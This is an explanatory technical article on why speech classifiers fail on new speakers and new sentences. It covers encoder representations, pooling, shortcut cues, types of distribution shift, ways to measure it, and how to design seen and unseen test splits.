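# Speaker and content shift in speech classifiers

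## What a speech recording carries and what a classifier takes from it

A speech classifier is a model that assigns a recording of speech one of a fixed set of labels, such as emotions, spoken commands, diagnoses, or "real" and "synthetic". Developers train the model on labelled recordings and then test it on others. Many classifiers score well when the test recordings share speakers or sentences with the training recordings, but much worse when the speakers or sentences are new. This happens partly because a recording mixes several kinds of information in one signal.

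A corpus of acted emotions shows how a recording mixes speaker, words and emotion. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes recordings of 24 professional actors, each speaking "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight emotional tones. Each file name encodes the actor, sentence and emotion. In the audio file 03-01-05-01-01-01-01, actor 1 speaks the "kids" sentence angrily. Changing the last field to 02 gives a different actor speaking the same sentence angrily, and changing the fifth field to 02 instead gives actor 1 speaking the "dogs" sentence angrily.

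An emotion classifier should output "angry" for all three files, although their waveforms have little in common. The files differ in voice or in linguistic content, which means the words and the phones (single speech sounds, such as the "s" in "see"). They also differ in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. Because the sentences are neutral in meaning, prosody carries most of the anger. Speakers tend to signal anger by talking louder and faster, with higher and more variable pitch.

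Prosody also depends on the speaker and the sentence. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, measured all 1,440 speech recordings relative to each actor's own neutral delivery to remove baseline differences in pitch and loudness between voices. Even so, in the strongly acted recordings, men varied their pitch significantly more in anger than in fear, while women showed no significant difference. A rule that separates anger from fear by pitch variation could therefore work on the men and do little for the women. Actors also varied their pitch and loudness more in the "kids" sentence than in the "dogs" sentence, even though the corpus designers had matched the two for syllable count, word frequency and familiarity.

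A speech recording also carries traces of the equipment. Livingstone and Russo recorded under tightly controlled conditions, using one studio and one microphone model at a distance of 20 cm. But they set the microphone level separately for each actor and later scaled each actor's track to a common peak, so the absolute loudness in a file reflects those settings as well as the voice. Equipment and recording conditions affect recordings much more outside a studio. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vox-Profile* that even a brief stretch of speech carries information about age, sex, accent, emotion and physical surroundings.

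### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate for speech models, three seconds of speech become 48,000 numbers. Most current classifiers reduce these numbers to one label in roughly the same way. In *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026), for example, a large pretrained network turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, a pooling step merges these into one vector, and a small trainable network with a final decision layer assigns the label.

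The vectors in the sequence are called frame vectors, because each describes a short slice, or frame, of audio. Engineers can design their contents by hand. Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, compute pitch and loudness every 10 milliseconds, along with a marker for whether the vocal folds are vibrating. These features leave out most of the wording, because vowels differ largely in how their energy spreads across frequencies, and the loudness measure adds 26 frequency bands into a single number.

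The alternative is a self-supervised encoder, a network that learns its own frame vectors from unlabelled speech. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most widely used. Its first layers produce a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of audio. Pretraining hides about half of these vectors from the rest of the network, a Transformer, which combines information from across the whole recording. For each hidden position, the network has to pick out the true speech unit from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones, taken from other hidden positions in the same recording. To choose well, it has to use the surrounding sounds.

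The wrong candidates come from the same recording, so the speaker's voice cannot identify the right one, but the vectors still carry information about the voice. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the vectors of wav2vec 2.0 models for four languages and could recover both the phone and the speaker. Speaker accuracy was highest in the early layers and phone accuracy in the middle ones, so the choice of layer changes the balance between voice and wording. For WavLM, a later encoder, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) added noise or a second talker to some of the pretraining audio and trained the network to predict the main speaker's original speech, partly to preserve speaker identity.

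A three-second recording now consists of about 150 vectors, each with 768 or 1,024 numbers depending on the model size. The decision layer needs a single vector of fixed length, whatever the duration of the recording. The usual solution is to average. If $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_T$ are the frame vectors, mean pooling gives

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t .$$

Many systems, including Kaloga and Kodrasi's, append the standard deviation of each component over time, which doubles the length and keeps some record of how much the speech varied. The result is the representation, or embedding, of the recording. In the simplest case the decision layer multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and converts the outcome into one probability per label:

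$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Developers often train only the last part of the classifier and freeze the encoder, as in *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark that reuses one encoder for many speech tasks. In fine-tuning, they also update the encoder's weights.

### Where voice and wording could drop out

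Each of these steps could discard information about the speaker or the sentence. Hand-designed pitch and loudness features discard most of both kinds of information before any learning, while a self-supervised encoder keeps most of it until the pooling step.

Averaging the frame vectors of an utterance removes only some of the information about its words. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect averaging to remove the words, which is that local phonetic detail cancels out while whatever stays constant through the utterance, such as the voice, gets stronger. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, tested how far this holds for older embeddings. One of them, the d-vector, is an average of frame vectors from a network trained only to tell speakers apart. From it, a small classifier could still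 identify which of 30 sentences the speaker had read, with nearly 95% accuracy. Classifiers using the same embedding did no better than chance at identifying the order of two utterances and could not reliably tell which individual words occurred. So the average had lost the individual words but kept enough of the overall mix of sounds to identify a sentence from a short list. Many emotion corpora contain fewer than 30 sentences, so this is enough for a classifier to tell their sentences apart. (Classifiers could also identify from the embeddings which of six handsets had made the recording, well above chance.) Averaging probably removes even less from a modern encoder, where each frame vector already contains information from the rest of the recording.

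That leaves the decision layer. Gubian and colleagues found that phones and speakers occupy largely separate directions in the vector space. A layer with zero weight along the speaker directions would ignore the voice and lose little about the phones. Nothing in ordinary training brings this about. The standard training objective, cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\log p_y ,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. Neither speaker nor sentence appears in it. The loss falls whenever $p_y$ rises, whatever property of the recording made it rise. If voice or wording helps to predict the label in the training data, training increases the weight on it. If it doesn't help, training has no particular reason to remove it either.

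How much the speaker's voice helps a classifier predict the label depends on the data. Each RAVDESS actor recorded every emotion, so knowing the actor does not reveal the label, though it can help a model fit the way that actor performs anger. In depression data, a speaker typically has one label throughout, so recognising the voice is enough to predict it. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Depression accuracy stayed between 62% and 67% when a representation carried almost no speaker identity, and was much higher only when identity was intact. A shortcut is a cue of this kind, which predicts the label in the available data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect.

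### Tasks where the words are the answer, and tasks where they are not

A speaker's voice should rarely determine the label in the tasks that matter here. Whether the wording should determine it depends on the task, so the meaning of a test on new sentences also depends on the task.

| Task | Label | Should the words determine it? | What a new sentence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Anger, sadness and so on | No in acted corpora with neutral sentences; partly in natural speech | Whether the same delivery gets the same label |
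| Spoken commands | A keyword or an intended action | Yes | Whether another phrasing of the same request gets the same label |
| Depression detection | Depressed or not | No when everyone reads the same text; partly in interviews | Whether the result survives a different text or question |
| Deepfake detection | Real or synthetic | No | Whether traces of synthesis remain detectable in other words and sounds |
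| Harmful-speech filtering | Harmful or acceptable | Mostly yes | Whether the filter covers harmful meanings in unfamiliar wording |

Changing the sentence should not change a deepfake detector's output, because any sentence can be real or synthetic. A command classifier has to respond to the words, so a fair test must vary the phrasing while keeping the meaning fixed. This is impossible with the Speech Commands dataset, one of those used in *Unsupervised Speech Representation Pooling Using Vector Quantization* (2023), because its labels are 35 keywords. A word outside the list has no correct label, so the natural test for this dataset is a new speaker.

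Both the words and the voice can convey emotion, so an emotion classifier may draw on either. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, examined a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on podcast speech to predict arousal (calm to active), valence (negative to positive) and dominance. They transcribed the test recordings and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral tone, which left the words as the main source of emotion. They then compared the model's predictions with the original human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement for arousal fell from 0.745 on the original recordings to 0.041 on the synthetic ones. For valence it fell only from 0.634 to 0.386, so a good part of the valence prediction came from the words. When the team froze the encoder and trained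 only the output layer, valence agreement on the synthetic speech was just 0.015, which shows that the model learned to use the words when the encoder was fine-tuned.

Whether that is a fault depends on the system's purpose. People express their mood in words, and a system for podcasts may reasonably use them. But the fine-tuned model also lowered its valence estimate when a neutral phrase contained a negation. The researchers suspect a spurious correlation, because negations went with slightly lower valence ratings in the training data. More recent systems vary widely in how much they rely on wording. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared three audio-language models (language models that accept sound as input) on a ratio that rises as predictions depend more on wording and less on speaking style. With wording grouped into seven clusters, Qwen2-Audio scored 0.787 and a model called Omni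 scored 0.020.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of recordings that receive the correct label. It can mislead when most recordings have the same label. Unweighted average recall (UAR) corrects for this by computing the share of correct answers within each class and averaging the results. If 90 recordings are neutral and 10 are angry, a classifier that always outputs "neutral" has an accuracy of 90% but a UAR of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

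Word error rate (WER) is a metric for speech recognition, where the output is a transcript. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system transcribes "kids are talking by the door" as "kids are walking by door", it gets one word wrong and misses another out of six, so its WER is 33%. WER can exceed 100% if the transcript contains enough extra words.

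Equal error rate (EER) applies to yes-or-no decisions based on a score. Suppose a deepfake detector gives higher scores to recordings that seem synthetic, and an operator flags everything above some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms on real speech but causes the detector to miss more fakes. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. If the detector flags 8% of real recordings and misses 8% of fakes, the EER is 8%. Chen and colleagues report that WavLM has an EER of 0.383% on one standard test of speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings come from the same person), and a word error rate of 1.8% on clearly read audiobooks.

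A detector with random scores has an EER of about 50%, since any threshold then flags the same share of real and synthetic recordings. An EER above 50% means that the scores tend to rank the two classes the wrong way round. At an EER of 60%, for example, the detector flags 60% of the real recordings and misses 60% of the fakes, so it flags real speech more often than synthetic speech. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this, because the EER is computed at the threshold that balances the two error rates on the test data. Reversing every score would bring the EER down to 40%, but a developer would need labelled recordings from the new conditions to know that the scores needed reversing. A value slightly above 50% may be chance on a small test set, but 60% on a large one suggests that some cue the detector relies on has the opposite relation to the label from the one it had in training.

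## What counts as speech outside the training distribution

Speech is outside the training distribution when the new recordings, as a group, differ from the training recordings. A difference between individual waveforms is not enough, because no two utterances have the same waveform. Let $x$ be the recording, $y$ its label, $s$ the speaker and $c$ the linguistic content. The training data come from a distribution $p(x, y, s, c)$, and the recordings the classifier is used on come from another, $q(x, y, s, c)$.

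Whether a new speaker or sentence gives a new value of $s$ (speaker) or $c$ (content) depends on how finely one describes them. If $s$ is the speaker's name, every new speaker is a new value. But a new speaker with an ordinary voice may add nothing new if $s$ is a set of vocal properties such as pitch range and accent. Similarly, a new sentence built from common sounds may add nothing new if $c$ is described by its sounds.

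### Four ways in which new speech can differ

The plainest difference is a value of $s$ or $c$ that never occurred in training. An emotion classifier trained on adults may have to label a small child, whose pitch lies above that of nearly all its training speakers. A deepfake detector trained on English may have to judge a language with phones that English lacks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, a study of image classifiers, call this diversity shift. For a property $z$ that does not itself determine the label, they add up the probability of all values that occur on only one side:

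$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)=0} |p(z)-q(z)| .$$

The result is 0 when training and use share all their values and 1 when they share none. In practice, there is no sharp line between unseen and rare values. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) therefore treats values that are scarce in training but common in testing as a separate problem. If 1% of the training speakers have a certain accent, the accent counts as seen, but poor performance on it adds little to the training loss.

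Familiar values can also occur in new combinations. Suppose a developer removes every RAVDESS recording in which actor 1 speaks the "dogs" sentence, trains on the rest and tests on the removed files. The training data include both the actor and the sentence, but never together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines a compositional shift as one where the test data contain combinations absent from training, although each individual value is present in training. A classifier that handles voice and wording separately should handle such a shift, while one that has memorised how each actor sounds on each sentence will not.

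Third, the relation between sound and label may change for a new speaker. Someone who always talks loudly may sound in a neutral mood the way other people sound when angry. If $z$ is the measured loudness, then $q(y \mid z)$ differs from $p(y \mid z)$. Much work on adapting speech models assumes this does not happen. For example, *E-BATS* (Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for adapting speech recognisers to noise and accents, assumes that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. That is reasonable for transcription, where the same sounds usually stand for the same letters, but less so for emotion. Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the model measures, because a longer recording may contain enough evidence to tell a loud person from an angry one.

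Finally, $s$ or $c$ may predict $y$ in the training data but not in use, which makes it a shortcut. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) gives an example from classifiers that identify which synthesiser produced a recording. If the training data contain only voice 1 from synthesiser A and only voice 2 from synthesiser B, the model may learn to tell the voices apart and nothing about the synthesisers. (The depression data mentioned earlier, with one label per speaker, offer a similar shortcut, as do corpora in which the sentence fixes the label.) Ye and colleagues measure this as correlation shift, using only values that occur on both sides:

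$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)\neq 0} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)| .$$

If both voices are equally common and each synthesiser uses each voice half the time in use, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.5. If the synthesisers swap voices completely, it is 1. In both cases, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ for the voice is 0 because no voice is new.

A shortcut and a changed relation look alike statistically, because in both a property of the recording goes with different labels than before. They differ in whether the property is legitimate evidence for the label. Loudness is legitimate evidence of anger, although it misleads when the speaker is habitually loud. A speaker's voice is not evidence of which synthesiser made the recording. No formula can make this distinction without a judgement about what the classifier is meant to detect. Ye and colleagues make that judgement by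 assuming that legitimate evidence always has the same relation to the label, so their two measures don't account for habitually loud speakers.

The best remedy may depend on the type of shift. On image benchmarks, Ye and colleagues found that most training methods designed for new conditions beat ordinary training on at most one type, either diversity shift or correlation shift. On datasets dominated by diversity shift, only three of the fifteen methods ranked above ordinary training.

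### One score and several new speakers

Suppose an emotion classifier reduces each recording to one score and outputs "angry" above 0 and "neutral" below. For familiar speakers, the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the mean is −1 for neutral recordings and +1 for angry ones. The classes are equally common. The threshold lies two standard deviations from each mean, so the error rate is $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$.

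For a new speaker with class means $b-d$ and $b+d$, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-d}{0.5}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b+d}{0.5}\right)\right].$$

Here $b$ shifts both classes by the same amount, and $d$ sets the distance between them. Re-centring means subtracting the speaker's average score from the score of each recording.

| Speaker | Neutral mean | Angry mean | Error | Error after re-centring |
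|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training speakers | −1 | +1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Adds 0.5 to every score | −0.5 | +1.5 | 8% | 2.3% |
| Adds 1 to every score | 0 | +2 | 25% | 2.3% |
| Expresses anger weakly | −0.25 | +0.25 | 31% | 31% |

The speaker who adds 1 is the habitually loud one. The classifier labels half of this person's neutral recordings as angry and misses almost none of the angry ones. Re-centring corrects this completely if the recordings used for the average are balanced between neutral and angry. If 80% of the recordings from the speaker who adds 0.5 are angry, the average is too high, and subtracting it raises the error from about 3% to 17%.

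Re-centring changes nothing for the speaker who expresses anger weakly, because that speaker's scores are already centred on 0. Multiplying the scores by four would restore the class means to −1 and +1 but would also multiply the noise by four. The threshold is already in the best place, so only a different measurement of the recording could lower the error. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) similarly distinguishes conditions missing from a detector's training data from irreducible overlap between real and synthetic speech. More recordings can cover the missing conditions but can't separate classes that overlap in everything the detector measures.

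A shortcut can produce the same 31% error. Suppose that the cue for anger contributes only −0.25 or +0.25 to the score, and that the voice contributes −0.75 or +0.75 because different people supplied the angry and neutral training recordings. Familiar speakers still give class means of −1 and +1 and an error of 2.3%. A new voice that resembles neither group contributes 0, which leaves means of −0.25 and +0.25. The new speaker may express anger as clearly as anyone, but the classifier had hardly learned to detect anger, and this wasn't visible when it was tested on familiar speakers.

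### How new sounds move a pooled vector

A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, but mean pooling makes its movements fairly easy to follow. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of frames that belong to phone $k$, and $\mathbf{m}_k$ the average vector of those frames. The pooled vector is then $\mathbf{r} = \sum_k \pi_k \mathbf{m}_k$. For a second recording, marked with a prime, the difference is

$$\mathbf{r}'-\mathbf{r} = \sum_k(\pi'_k-\pi_k)\,\mathbf{m}_k + \sum_k \pi'_k\,(\mathbf{m}'_k-\mathbf{m}_k).$$

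The sum with $\pi'_k-\pi_k$ comes from a different mix of phones. The sum with $\mathbf{m}'_k-\mathbf{m}_k$ comes from the same phones sounding different because the voice, pitch or neighbouring sounds are different.

Averaging the frame vectors reduces the effect of an unfamiliar phone. If the phone fills 5% of the frames, it moves the pooled vector by a twentieth of the distance between its own vector and the vectors it replaces. The effect can be larger in short recordings, since one phone can fill a fifth of a spoken command. If a recording has only familiar phones but in unusual proportions, the pooled vector stays within the region that the familiar phone vectors span, though it may fall in a part of that region that no training sentence reached.

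If a new voice or a raised pitch adds the same displacement to every phone, the pooled vector moves by that full displacement, however long the recording. Either change should therefore move the pooled vector more consistently than a new sentence does.

The effect of unfamiliar phone sequences is harder to predict. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that the vector for one phone also contains information about neighbouring phones, with a separate set of directions for each position. A new sequence therefore produces new frame vectors. But if the contributions from each position add together, the average of the frame vectors counts each phone once as itself, once as a predecessor and once as a successor, whatever the order, and so loses most of the sequence information. How much it retains depends on how far real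 encoders depart from simple addition.

All of this assumes that an unfamiliar sound gets an unfamiliar vector. An encoder may instead map it to the nearest sound from its training. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tested two phone recognisers on 43 languages absent from their training. It ranked the recordings of each language by how strongly the model's internal state pointed to one training language. For sounds which that training language lacks, the share recognised correctly was lower in the highest third of recordings than in the lowest, by 0.053 in one model and 0.060 in the other. For sounds that the two languages share, it was slightly higher, so poor audio cannot explain the drop. If the models mapped the foreign sounds to familiar categories, the vectors could look ordinary even though the output was wrong.

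### How encoders arrange voices and sounds

Whether a new speaker adds a constant or weakens the contrast depends on the geometry of the encoder. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied networks pretrained to predict upcoming audio. They averaged the frame vectors for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, then found the directions along which each set of averages varied most. In one model, the similarity between a leading speaker direction and the closest phone direction averaged only 0.13, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

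Subtracting each speaker's average vector raised the error of a linear classifier that identifies the speaker using a single frame from 0.45% to 76%, while phone error stayed at about 25%. So much of a voice's effect on these vectors is a constant offset, which the subtraction removes. Some speaker information remains, because guessing among 40 speakers would give an error of 97.5%.

Pitch patterns are harder to separate from the speaker's voice than phones are. Gubian and colleagues extended the analysis to lexical tones, the pitch movements that distinguish words in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Removing the speaker directions removed a larger share of the variation in tones than in phones. Emotion also depends heavily on pitch, so a new voice may disturb an emotion classifier more than a phone recogniser, although Gubian and colleagues did not test emotion.

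Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, looked at where pitch goes. They split WavLM's frame vectors into two factors,

$$\mathbf{X} \approx \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{S},$$

where each row of $\mathbf{X}$ is a frame, $\mathbf{C}$ describes the content of each frame in 64 numbers, and $\mathbf{S}$ is a matrix belonging to one speaker that turns content into that speaker's version of it. To estimate $\mathbf{C}$, they matched frames from different speakers that sounded alike in content. For a new speaker they keep $\mathbf{C}$ and solve for a new $\mathbf{S}$. A matrix can do more than add a constant. It can also stretch or shrink the differences between sounds, so this description leaves room for speakers whom re-centring does not help.

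The leading speaker dimension encoded gender and most of the information about a speaker's average pitch. A later content dimension encoded pitch movement within an utterance, and an early one encoded loudness. The team then changed one dimension at a time and converted the vectors back into sound. Changing the speaker dimension moved average pitch between about 100 and 250 Hz, and large changes altered the perceived gender. Changing the content dimension for pitch movement varied pitch between about 100 and 300 Hz without altering the perceived gender. So a high voice and a high-pitched delivery shift the vectors in different directions, even when the measured pitch is the same.

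In the same experiment, the network that generates the sound failed outside the learned region. When the team pushed the content dimension of a low-pitched utterance down by more than five standard deviations, a larger shift than any ordinary speaker would cause, the network added noise and the pitch jumped up.

New phones fit into the geometry better than one might expect. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested whether phones combine like sums. The sounds "d" and "t" differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do "b" and "p". If voicing is a fixed direction, then

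$$\mathbf{r}_{b} \approx \mathbf{r}_{p} + (\mathbf{r}_{d}-\mathbf{r}_{t}).$$

The team counted such an analogy as successful if the computed vector was closer to the target phone than a random other phone was, though not as close as another example of the target itself. Being closer than a random phone is a fairly weak test. Using encoders pretrained only on English, they tested 468 analogies on recordings from 95 other languages, and 68% of these analogies involved at least one phone that English lacks. WavLM succeeded on 93% of the 468. Even if every failure had involved a non-English phone, WavLM would have succeeded on about 90% of the analogies with such phones. HuBERT, another self-supervised encoder, succeeded on only 45% and wav2vec 2.0 on only 39%, so WavLM's result does not hold for encoders in general.

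Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, used an English corpus to estimate one such direction in WavLM for each property of a phone, such as voicing or nasality. They then identified phones in the 95 languages by finding the best match in a table of phone properties. With the true phone boundaries supplied, the error was 6.4 on phones that occurred in the English data and 9.4 on phones that did not. The metric penalizes near misses less, so these figures do not mean that over 90% of the phones were exactly correct. The increase of almost half is not trivial, but the method clearly still matched unseen phones to the correct phone or a similar one in general.

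A classifier trained on top of an orderly encoder can still fail. Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned WavLM on the same English data to label each frame with a phone. Its error was 8.7 on English and 40.2 on the 95 languages. When the lookup method had to find its own boundaries, its error rose only from 22.9 to 24.3, though it was much worse than the classifier on English. Since both systems started from WavLM, the classifier's large rise in error must come from what fine-tuning did to the encoder and its output layer.

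### Ways to measure the shift

A common measure for a single recording is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides distance in each direction by how much the training data usually vary in that direction. As *MahaVar* (2026) describes it, one computes the mean training vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_y$ for each label and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ shared by all labels, and takes the distance to the nearest mean:

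$$d(\mathbf{r}) = \min_y \sqrt{(\mathbf{r}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_y)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_y)} .$$

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2023) computes Mahalanobis distances at every Transformer layer of a speech model to flag dialects missing from training. The formula assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that real features often violate this assumption, and that first scaling every feature vector to the same length improves detection.

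Speech that lies farther from the training data is not always more likely to be misclassified. For the speaker who adds 1 in the worked example, the average neutral score is 0 and the average angry score is 2. Both are two standard deviations from the nearest training mean, but the classifier gets half of the neutral recordings wrong and almost none of the angry ones. The weak speaker's class means are only 1.5 standard deviations away, yet that speaker has the highest error of all the speakers.

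Other measures compare whole groups of recordings. Dong and colleagues use the Fréchet distance, which adds the squared distance between the two mean vectors to a term for the difference in spread. Simulated background hiss moved the mean by 0.031, real street, café and bus noise by 0.029, and a change of speaking style by only 0.004. They took these vectors from the first layers of the network, before the Transformer, so speaking style may matter more in the representation a classifier receives. Because most of the shift in noise was in the mean, they corrected it by adding one fitted vector to all frames of an utterance, which is close to re-centring. This cut word error from 34.2% to 24.0% on a noisy test set. *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations* (2026) also uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of vectors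 without assuming a normal distribution.

These distances mix up voice, wording and microphone. To isolate the wording, one can compare phone distributions. If $P$ and $Q$ are the phone frequencies in training and test, and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},$$

which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no phones in common. In a broad American transcription, each of the two RAVDESS sentences has 18 phones. The "kids" sentence has two "k" sounds where the "dogs" sentence has a "g" and an "s", and the other 16 phones are the same. The divergence is 2/18, or about 0.11. Training on one sentence and testing on the other is therefore a mild test of new phones, although the order of the sounds and the way actors deliver them also differ.

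Researchers often check for information about the voice by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to identify the speaker from the representation. High accuracy means that the main classifier could use this information as a shortcut, but not that it does. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) added a vector pointing from male towards female voices at one layer of a wav2vec 2.0 speech recogniser. A probe at the next layer then classified 99.87% of the men's recordings as female, up from 8.09%, but word error rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer the shift had almost vanished. A recogniser trained to ignore the voice may well undo such a change, but an emotion classifier might not.

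### What a fall in accuracy or a t-SNE plot leaves open

A fall in accuracy gives the size of the damage but not the cause, as the two routes to 31% show. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split such a fall into parts. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the expected error on input $x$ under the training and the new relation between input and label, and let $M$ now be a distribution over inputs that are common in both sets. Then

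$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \big(E_M[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big) + E_M[R_Q-R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_M[R_Q]\big).$$

Cai and colleagues divide a model's drop in performance on new data into three parts: a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, a changed relation between inputs and labels on inputs common to the old and new data, and poor results on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To find the common inputs, they train a separate classifier to distinguish old data from new and give the most weight to the examples it cannot clearly assign to either.

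Speech makes this harder because a classifier can tell almost any new voice from the old ones, so hardly any inputs are shared. One way around this, which the method allows, is to compare recordings on selected features, such as pitch relative to the speaker's average. Even then, the middle part includes both shortcuts and real differences in how people express the label.

A t-SNE plot is weaker evidence. t-SNE draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and generally keeps close neighbours together. It does not preserve long distances, and the layout changes with the settings, so the gap between two clusters has no fixed meaning. A separate cluster of new speakers shows that they differ consistently in some way. If the decision layer gives that difference no weight, every recording in the cluster can still get the right label.

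Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, present such a plot for natural speech and several synthesisers, but they also measure distances in the original space. They trained deepfake detectors on one synthesiser at a time and tested them on two unseen ones. The detector trained on the synthesiser closest to the unseen pair caught 28.6% of the fakes, and the other three caught between 7.6% and 10.7%. The team concludes that closeness to the unseen synthesisers predicts success, but this rests mostly on one case, because the detector trained on the second-closest synthesiser did worst of the four.

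New phonetic and prosodic patterns plausibly displace representations, and the pitch experiments show this directly for pitch. Whether the displacement causes a classifier's errors is a separate question. To test this, an experimenter could resynthesise the same recordings with only the pitch range or the phones changed, and check that the vectors move further than they do between ordinary training speakers. If displacement causes the errors, they should increase with it. The decisive test would be to move the vectors back and see whether the errors disappear, with a random displacement of the same length as a control. If the errors remain after the vectors have returned to the learned region, it is more likely that the classifier relies on a shortcut or that the speaker expresses the label differently.

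## How seen and unseen test splits are built

To find out whether new speakers or new sentences cause a classifier's errors, researchers need test recordings in which only one of the two is new. Ordinary splits rarely provide them. A random split usually puts the same people and sentences on both sides. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that many existing methods for CREMA-D, a corpus of acted emotions, train and test on the same actors, and that every method it compared lost accuracy when tested on new actors. A speaker-independent split keeps test speakers out of training, but the two sides may still share sentences. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this overlap in lipreading, where a model transcribes speech from video. The published protocol tests on new speakers, but 63.2% of the validation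 clips contain sentences that other people speak in the training data.

### The four-cell design

A full test sorts recordings by whether the speaker and the sentence each appear in the training data. Suppose 10 speakers each read the same 20 sentences, for 200 recordings in total, and a researcher holds out 2 speakers and 4 sentences.

| | 16 training sentences | 4 held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
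| 8 training speakers | 128 recordings, used for training | 32 recordings, only the sentence is new |
| 2 held-out speakers | 32 recordings, only the speaker is new | 8 recordings, both are new |

The researcher trains one model on the 128 recordings and tests it on every cell, so differences in results between cells cannot come from differences in training data. However, this leaves 72 of the 200 recordings out of training. If the researcher added the 32 recordings in which held-out speakers read training sentences to the training set, those speakers would no longer be new in the cell of 8.

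For an emotion classifier, every speaker should read every sentence in every emotion, which multiplies the number of recordings by the number of emotions. If each sentence were read in only one emotion, holding out sentences would also change the mix of emotions. The same crossing works for other pairs of properties, such as speaker and synthesiser in the deepfake benchmark *TwinShift* (2025).

The table has no test recordings of a familiar speaker saying a familiar sentence, which are needed as the baseline for measuring any drop. The training recordings cannot be the baseline because the model may have memorised them. One solution is to record each sentence twice. Speakers in Fluent Speech Commands, a corpus that Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, recorded each command twice, so one take could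 go into training and the other into the test. Another solution is to hold out a different pair of sentences for each of the 8 training speakers, which leaves 112 of the 128 recordings for training and 16 for the baseline. Every speaker and every sentence still occurs in training, but these 16 combinations do not.

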